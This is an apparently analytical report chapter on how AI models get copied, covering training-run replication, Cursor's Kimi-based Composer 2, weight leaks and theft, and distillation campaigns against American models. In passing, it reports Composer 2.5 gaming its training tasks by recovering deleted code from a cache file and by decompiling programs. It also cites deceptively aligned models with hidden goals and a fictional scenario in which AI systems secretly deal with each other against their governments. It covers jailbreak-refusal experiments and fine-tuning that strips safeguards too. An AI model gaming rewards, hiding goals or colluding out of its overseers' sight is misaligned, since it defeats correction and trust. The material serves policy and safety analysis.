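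Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the reinforcement learning itself on a smaller scale. They applied DeepSeek's published method to a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters and at first scored 30 on a mathematics competition test. DeepSeek had reported 47 with a base model of the same kind and size. In March 2025 the researchers published a revised method, DAPO, that scored 50. The details missing from DeepSeek's account had made a large difference, but a capable team took only about two months to find substitutes. The team devised these substitutes itself, so it matched DeepSeek's score with a different method.

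### Repeating a fully open run

A few developers publish nearly everything about how they trained a model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 also released the data, the code and saved weights from the stages of training, so an outsider who wants to repeat the run mainly needs the chips.

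In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this with a smaller model from DataDecide, an earlier Ai2 release. DataDecide includes 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 mixes of data, with three seeds for each mix. The researchers repeated one of these runs twice, using the original code, the same data in the same order, and starting weights that matched Ai2's to the last bit. Only the chips and supporting software differed, and the researchers did not fix the order in which numbers were added.

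They then gave the original and the repeats the same safety fine-tuning. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between refusal rates across the prompts, correcting for the randomness of the responses. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models were strong and weak against the same prompts.

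| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, fine-tuned with examples in a different order | 0.985 |
| The same data, data order and starting weights, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with a different pretraining seed | 0.814 |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 |

The bottom figure is an average over all 25 data mixes, and the others are for the one mix the researchers studied most closely. All the models had the same architecture and safety fine-tuning, which may explain why even the lowest correlation is fairly high.

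Repeating the run with everything supplied made the models only slightly more alike than choosing a new seed did. The two repeats ran on the same kind of chips and still correlated with each other at only 0.851, so moving to different hardware was not the main reason for the differences. Sharing just the starting weights or just the data order with another run had no detectable effect. Ordinary rounding differences were apparently enough to produce a model with its own pattern of weaknesses.

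Across all 25 data mixes, the average correlation was 0.984 for models built on the same base model and 0.811 for those that shared only the data. A prompt that got past one model's refusals at least nine times in ten did equally well against another model built on the same base in 75% of cases, and against a model from a different pretraining run on the same data in 61%. The pattern was distinctive enough to identify every time which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from, which is relevant to tests for copied weights.

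The recipe had more influence on how often a model failed than on where it failed. Differences in the data accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rates, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the fine-tuning examples for the remaining 19%. These estimates have wide ranges, but they suggest that a state following a rival's recipe should expect a similar overall level of safety, though it would have to test its own system to find the weak points.

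The automatic judge used to identify refusals missed many of them. By its count, models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average, but a check against human labels reduced this to 28%. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models by hand. In these labels, models with the same base still resembled each other more than models from separate runs, but the difference was smaller than under the automatic judge and the margin of error was wide.

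Chance still matters when copiers start from the same weights, but less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers made five versions of a model by fine-tuning it on the same data with different random seeds. They repeated this for several models and datasets. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by amounts that varied between versions.

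### Would larger models be more alike?

The case for expecting larger models to converge comes from statistics. When a model predicts a quantity, its expected squared error is the sum of variance, noise and the square of the bias. Bias is the gap between the right answer and the average prediction over many training runs. Variance measures how much the predictions from individual runs differ from that average, so as variance falls, separately trained models give more similar predictions.

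Statisticians traditionally expected variance to grow with the size of a model, because a large model can fit chance features of its training data. Experiments on neural networks published around 2020 found that variance instead rises until the model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, then falls. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) had already proved a limited version of this for the variance that comes from random starting weights. Under simplifying assumptions about training, and with the data fixed, this variance is at most 2CL²/N, where N is the number of parameters, C is a constant, and L measures how sharply the prediction can change when the weights change. Doubling the number of parameters halves this limit if L stays the same, but the limit does not shrink if L grows as fast as the square root of N.

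There is also evidence that neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. If simple solutions are few and easy to find, separate runs should tend to arrive at similar ones.

Neither argument covers every source of variation. In some analyses, the variance due to the choice of training data levels off as models grow instead of disappearing. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found significant differences between repeated runs of BERT-Large, a Google language model from 2018. Even when average variance is low, two models could agree on almost every ordinary request and disagree on a rare, dangerous one.

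Hubinger's claim was about goals, which are harder to compare than predictions. Two deceptively aligned models might give almost identical answers while hiding different goals, or fail on different prompts while pursuing the same goal. The refusal experiments count against the idea that repeated runs share specific faults, but they do not test whether the models share a goal, or whether models this small have goals at all.

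Measurements at different model sizes only partly support the convergence argument. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models became more alike late in training, but their largest model had 410 million parameters. In the refusal experiments, the correlation between separate runs on the same data was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. These figures show no steady trend, and three sizes are too few to establish one with confidence.

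Kimi K2 has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these models and 2,500 times as many as the largest in *PolyPythias*. All the *PolyPythias* models did no better than guessing on several of the harder tests, so their results can't show how consistent advanced reasoning is across runs, let alone long-term planning or deception. Experiments on small models can show that rounding differences are enough to make two runs diverge, and that models with equal test scores can give different answers.

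Some patterns carry over from one model size to another. Van der Wal and colleagues built a statistical description of training from their 31-million-parameter models and used it to pick out the two failed runs at 410 million. The method did not work when they started from the 14-million-parameter models. Success over a 13-fold increase in size is encouraging, but a frontier model also goes through long reinforcement learning. During that stage, a small early difference between two runs could grow by changing what each model attempts, or the rewards could push both models towards the same behaviour. Chang and colleagues stopped before the reinforcement-learning stages of the recipe they followed, so their results do not show which of these, if either, happens.

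Larger tests are possible but expensive. Another research team trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from different starting weights, and each took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip. At frontier scale, even a second run would be a major expense. A developer with only one run cannot tell which of its model's faults came from the recipe and which from chance.

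## Chinese open weights inside American products

A company that downloads a finished model avoids the expense of a second training run and the risk that the run will turn out differently. The best-documented case of such reuse between rival states involves Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor. In March 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software inside Cursor. The company presented Composer 2 as its own and did not mention that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot AI in Beijing had published two months earlier.

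### How the origin came out

A developer who posts as Fynn found the connection within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn passed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed each request. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked such inspection for its previous model and quickly did so again. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection the same day. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

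K2.5's licence allows companies to modify and sell the model. Under a clause that a user quoted on Hacker News, products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Anysphere had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue was more than 1 billion dollars, or over 80 million a month, so the condition appears to have covered Cursor.

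Moonshot did not complain and said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models. That partnership may have had its own terms on attribution. Either way, Moonshot permitted the copying, and the dispute was about disclosure.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor tested several open-weight models before choosing K2.5. It compared how much they knew about programming, how well they could work out a file's contents after a long series of edits, and how accurately they predicted Cursor's own code. The other candidates the report names, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, are also Chinese.

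American developers offered few alternatives of that size. Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. Meta had published two Llama 4 models, which VentureBeat considered badly lacking, and had indefinitely delayed a much larger one.

Cursor trained K2.5 further in two stages. In the first stage, it resumed pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code, then fine-tuned the model on examples of coding tasks. In the second, it used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with all the model's parameters open to adjustment. Cursor rewarded good code and clear communication, and penalised wasted effort on easy requests.

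The table gives scores that Cursor measured with its own software. The figures in brackets are the ones Moonshot reported for K2.5.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 |

Cursor had specialised Composer 2 for its customers' work, and the model improved most on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) there and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test made up mainly of isolated bug fixes, it barely exceeded the score Moonshot reported for the original model.

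Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's training, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the next version started from the same K2.5 weights. The Decoder reports in *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* that Cursor put its own share for that version at 85%, nearly six times the computation in the base. Both figures come from Cursor, which gave the first while Fynn was calling Composer 2 "just Kimi K2.5 with RL".

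A share of computation is also a poor measure of how much of a model is new. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate attempts, and the model may learn little from each. After every step of this training, Cursor sent the changes in the weights to the machines running the model. Each set of changes compressed to a few gigabytes, while the whole model takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. But small changes can add up over many steps, and the extra pretraining also changed the weights, so the finished weights may be very different from K2.5's.

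In one of its smaller experiments, Cursor gave three versions of a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, different amounts of extra pretraining and then identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Cursor used this result to justify its extra pretraining, but it also suggests that a company gains from starting with a better base model.

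Cursor probably took on some of Moonshot's fine-tuning as well. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists the final weights as public but lists none from the end of pretraining. If Cursor used the public weights, it started from a finished assistant, including any habits and refusals Moonshot had trained into it.

### Moving away from the Chinese base

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, and said this model would use ten times as much total computation. In July 2026 SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere in August, at an implied value of $60 billion.

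Cursor later told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. Engadget reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) that the product still offered Anthropic's and Google's models and some open-weight ones, but that OpenAI had extended the product's access only temporarily.

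Anysphere therefore used a copied base while that was the cheapest way to get a strong model, and began training from scratch once it had a partner with enough chips. Hubinger's cost argument is weakest for companies with very high demand, and Anysphere may have become one. The political pressure and the new owner make it hard to tell how much cost mattered in the decision to train from scratch.

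### Airbnb, DoorDash and Microsoft

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation into such models in April 2026. They first wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb, as Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap". He had also said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

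Airbnb told the committees that it used Alibaba's models in customer support. DoorDash, the food delivery company, said it had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models. The committees' November report called for bans in government systems but, as Yeni Şafak points out, did not establish that the three companies' use of these models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information.

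The committees acknowledged that companies had ordinary commercial reasons for choosing Chinese models. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they cited competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. In Cursor's own comparison, Composer 2.5 cost less than a dollar per CursorBench task, while competing models cost up to eleven dollars.

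Microsoft told the news site Axios in June 2026 that it was evaluating a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper model for its Copilot Cowork agent. It would run the model on Azure, its own cloud service. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) cites this as Microsoft exploring Chinese weights, but an evaluation does not show that Microsoft put the model into its product.

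Ferrari also points out that restrictions on Chinese apps address the transfer of users' data to China, which need not happen when a company runs downloaded weights on its own servers. Running the weights locally does not address the committees' other worry, that Chinese developers may have built censorship or security weaknesses into them, because these would be present wherever the weights ran.

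### How common is it?

The committees found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Public measures from 2025 give very different impressions because they count different things:

- Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face counted downloads from Hugging Face. Chinese models made up about 17% in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones.
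- OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz counted tokens passing through OpenRouter's marketplace. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly use over a year, and nearly 30% in some weeks.
- Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that these models accounted for only about 1% of businesses' use of language models through APIs.

Downloads are the weakest measure of use, since a downloaded file may never be used or may serve millions of people. OpenRouter's customers are worldwide and include many developers who switch easily between models, so its figures probably overstate use by large American companies. Menlo's estimate is closer to what the committees wanted to know, but it would miss a company that runs the weights itself. All three measures predate Composer 2, and none would automatically count a customer of an American product as a user of the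 Chinese weights inside it.

In the foreword to their report, the committees' chairmen explain that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Asking the company may not reveal the origin either. When someone asked in October 2025 whether Cursor's first Composer model was a fine-tuned open-source model, a Cursor researcher replied that the company's main focus was reinforcement learning. Willison (2025) called the researcher's answers evasive.

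Reuters reported in *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* that the US government had considered requiring companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Testing a model's behaviour might help check such disclosures. Chang and colleagues could identify a model's pretraining run from which prompts got past its refusals, but their models had received only light safety training. Training as extensive as Cursor's could hide that pattern.

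Tracing reused weights would also miss models that were trained with the help of Chinese models but don't reuse their weights. Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed that it used Kimi K2.5 in some of the training of Inkling, its open-weight model of July 2026. Ferrari attributes this to American developers' bans on distillation, because American companies that respect the bans cannot use the best American models as teachers and turn to Chinese ones instead.

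### American weights in Chinese military research

Weights had earlier moved in the other direction, from the United States to China. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to make ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

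The researchers used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta executive called a drop in the ocean compared with the data behind large models. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the armed forces had put ChatBIT into service.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban on someone who already had the weights. The company said one outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. Days later, it announced it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

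Chinese military buyers then turned to DeepSeek, a domestic model. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen procurement notices from that year in which parts of the armed forces mentioned it. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had already shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. The notices show what the buyers wanted, but they are little evidence of how well any of it works.

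In both countries, users adopted the rival country's weights when those were the best available for free. The Chinese armed forces had a domestic alternative within months of the ChatBIT report, and Cursor began moving to one in 2026.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025, is a simpler case than Composer 2. The company made it by retraining DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics. The company then collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and fine-tuned the model on factual answers with the reasoning behind them.

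This was a tiny addition to the original training. Even if each example contained 2,000 tokens, the set would total 80 million, while DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion. Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using human reviewers and other language models as judges. It reported that the model answered them without R1's censorship and scored about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

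Some of the old behaviour remained in a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version descended from Meta's Llama. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), by Rager and colleagues, found that this version resisted censorship in its normal form, but that a quantised copy, which stores the weights in fewer bits, again gave refusals in line with Chinese government policy. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning had made small adjustments on top of the old behaviour, and rounding the weights removed some of them. This is only one model, but it shows that a derived model can pass its developer's tests and still contain behaviour from an earlier model.

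Fine-tuning can remove useful behaviour just as easily. The House chairmen warn that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computation can strip the safeguards from the latest open-weight model by Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.

Further training can also introduce faults that the original developer did not cause. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. The model sometimes found shortcuts. In one case it recovered the details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a finished program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor attributes these shortcuts to its large-scale use of artificial tasks, so another company's model built on K2.5 would not necessarily share them.

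### Are the descendants still the same system?

A lightly retrained model such as R1 1776 mostly inherits the weaknesses of its base model. Perplexity changed one kind of behaviour and left the rest of the model close to the original. The refusal experiments support this, because the models that Chang and colleagues fine-tuned from the same base failed on nearly the same prompts. A weakness found in DeepSeek-R1 is therefore likely to exist in R1 1776 too, unless Perplexity trained specifically against it.

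Composer 2 is better described as a new system derived from K2.5. Cursor chose the tasks and rewards that shaped its behaviour and, if Robinson's figure is right, supplied most of the computation used to train it. K2.5's weaknesses are still a good guide to what to test for, but nobody can say how many remain in Composer 2 without directly comparing the two models' failures.

These companies did what Hubinger expected of ordinary customers, despite political rivalry. But they did not converge on one system, since Anysphere chose Kimi, Airbnb chose Qwen, and Microsoft evaluated DeepSeek. They also did not copy the most advanced models, whose weights were not for sale. In mid-July 2026, according to Ferrari, the best model with published or promised weights ranked fourth in the world, behind three entries from Anthropic and OpenAI. A fault in Kimi K2.5 could spread to every product built on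 it without reaching the most advanced models.

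## Taking a system without permission: stolen weights and harvested outputs

Anysphere and Airbnb used weights that Chinese developers had chosen to publish. The strongest American models are available only through hosted access, so a rival that wants to copy one must steal its weights or train another model on its answers. American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers have used such answers for training on an enormous scale. Confirmed thefts of weights are much rarer.

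### Two leaks and few known thefts

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to five AI developers to warn them about the theft of model weights. Reuters noted that few cases are known. The two best-known losses were leaks of files that the developer had already sent to outsiders.

Meta announced its first Llama models in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but they kept spreading. Ten days after the leak, Stanford researchers showed that anyone with the weights could adapt the model for little money. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama, which had 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's hosted models. Generating the examples and training the model cost less than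 600 dollars in total.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer recognise its file but not retrieve it.

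Thieves have also taken information about how to build AI systems. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. The files could help a rival build and run a training cluster, but did not include a finished model.

Some thefts may be missing from the short list of known cases, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. But if Chinese companies had the weights of the best American models, they would have little need to collect those models' answers through fake accounts. The accusations of harvesting, if true, are therefore weak evidence that the companies don't have the weights, though an intelligence agency could still hold a copy that it doesn't share.

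### How well developers guard their weights

RAND's 2024 study of weight security defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
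| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level costs far more to reach than the one below, partly because strong security slows the developer's staff. RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years of work and help from governments.

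In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, then its best model. The company aimed to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target it. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as of 2025, uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are the companies' own targets, and no outsider has published a test of whether their defences meet them.

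### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a Chinese state agency stealing the weights of Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-2 does much of the AI research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. DeepCent, China's leading developer, had been about six months behind. The stolen weights let it run the best American model without paying for the training run or working out how the model was trained.

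The theft doesn't let China catch up, because Agent-2 is most useful when a developer can run many copies at once, and AI 2027 assumes that China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Running a few copies takes little hardware. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, the developer's training chips could run about 140,000 copies. A thief with an eighth as many chips could run about 17,500, so its automated research would advance more slowly even with identical weights.

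The stolen file also goes out of date quickly. OpenBrain tightens its security and uses Agent-2 to help build Agent-3, which is running by March. DeepCent has to make its own improvements or steal again.

The stolen file also comes with no assurance about how the model will behave. The thief lacks the developer's test results, training records and staff who know the model's odd habits. The thief can retrain the model to take orders in Chinese from new operators, but would struggle to tell whether an older aim or a backdoor remained. The Soviet physicists who received Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb could check it against their own calculations, but nobody has an equally dependable way to calculate what a set of weights will do. In both of the scenario's endings, China's later system secretly makes a deal with its American counterpart at the Chinese government's expense.

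*AI 2027* is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its authors found plausible, but its reasoning about chips and updates doesn't depend on the plot. A stolen system would also have exactly the same faults as the original, as Hubinger expected of sold copies, but the thief couldn't ask the developer about them.

### What American companies and agencies allege

A developer that cannot get a model's weights can still query the model and collect its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so by its account the developers used resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced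 each one that Anthropic closed.

DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which would supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs. In other requests, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, or to produce politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the safe versions to teach its own models to avoid such topics. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

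Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators on 10 June. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 a day per account, which would not look strange for a working programmer. Anthropic says it recognises such campaigns when many accounts send near-identical requests about the same narrow skill.

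By September Anthropic had raised its count to nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint in February, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions.

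The US government repeated the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" run mostly from China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that he named no companies and accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. He also acknowledged that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). TechRadar reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

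On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to those three. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies said Moonshot alone had drawn on 18 American models.

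China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that an embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory in September as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Chinese regulators had been less dismissive in July, when American officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. This account comes from an American official quoted by Reuters in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

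The Chinese officials were right that distillation is common. Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee. Academics routinely distil commercial models too. The dispute is about false accounts, breaches of suppliers' terms of service and the use of the results to compete. American developers are in an awkward position because authors and artists are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

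### Which claims have public evidence

Published papers show that Chinese researchers have trained models on the outputs of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications. They found that several institutions with military links had also collected such outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

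These documents describe far smaller collections than the ones Anthropic alleges. The public evidence for the covert campaigns is mainly the word of the companies and agencies making the accusations. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, which rest on IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. It says it traced accounts in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers. It has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check these claims. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and advocates tighter chip controls, and it argued in the same post that the covert campaigns strengthen the case for those controls. Still, the detail of the accusations and a similar complaint from OpenAI count in their favour.

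The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. Reuters found Chinese government documents encouraging distillation to make industrial AI cheaper, but none telling companies to distil American models.

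The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models and listed Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the sources. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before any of those four existed, so their outputs could have helped train only later versions. Of the American models that SecureWorld lists for DeepSeek, only some variants of GPT-4 were old enough to have contributed to the originals.

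The timing also limits what Moonshot could have gained from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the agencies said it had used to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026 and K3 in July. A few weeks would be enough for a round of fine-tuning but not for pretraining a model of K3's size. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That fits the agencies' claim, although Anthropic may well have been their source. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

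People disagree most about how much distillation explains China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation, an anonymous source told The Business Times. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If these accounts are right, Z.AI and Moonshot relied on American models' outputs enough that losing them caused delays. Both still kept releasing models. Z.AI brought out GLM-5.4 in November, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

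### What a model can learn from answers

A developer that distils its own model can record the probability the teacher gives every possible next token, then train the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Fehlauer and colleagues used the same measure to compare training runs. A customer with hosted access usually receives only the text, so it trains the student to reduce −log q(s) for each token s that the teacher wrote, where q(s) is the probability the student gives s.

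Training a student on the teacher's sampled answers aims at the same result as training it on the teacher's full probabilities. If the teacher chooses tokens with probabilities p(s) and the student assigns them probabilities q(s), the average of −log q(s) over the teacher's answers equals the divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so reducing the average also reduces the divergence. But each answer is a single sample, and the student needs many samples to learn what it could get at once from a full list of probabilities.

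The alleged collections are small compared with a pretraining dataset. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion used to pretrain Kimi K2. At 50,000 tokens each, which is plausible only for long coding sessions, the share would be about 1%. But the collection is large for fine-tuning. K2's own fine-tuning included tens of thousands of synthetic examples of tool use, roughly a hundredth of the 3.4 million exchanges.

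Distillation can therefore improve how a model reasons, uses tools and writes code, but it cannot replace pretraining. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly expects safeguards against distillation to slow updates to existing models, and limits on rented computing power to do more damage to the large pretraining runs needed for new flagship models.

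A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for many overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 750 could hold about 38 copies of K3's 1.56-terabyte file if no memory were set aside for serving users. That many chips is plenty for collecting answers and fine-tuning smaller models, but far too few for pretraining a frontier model. Moonshot prefers to rent chips abroad, and expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

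The developer that collects the answers also decides which of the teacher's behaviours to keep. A student trained on enough refusals will learn to refuse, but the developer can discard them and train only on the useful answers. This is why Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. In most cases the student receives neither the supplier's filters nor its weights, so the developer has no safety measures to strip out, although Kratsios said that the campaigns allow this. A student's behaviour can also depart far from its teacher's. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for politically safe wording, which would have been used to train a kind of censorship that Anthropic had not built into Claude.

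Besides blocking accounts, suppliers can make their answers less useful for distillation. The September advisory recommends giving suspected distillers subtly worse responses, for example with shallower reasoning, without telling them. A student model trained on these would learn less from the same number of questions. But The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Such mistakes would be hard to avoid if a typical account in a distillation campaign sends only a few dozen requests a day.

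### Hidden traits in harmless-looking data

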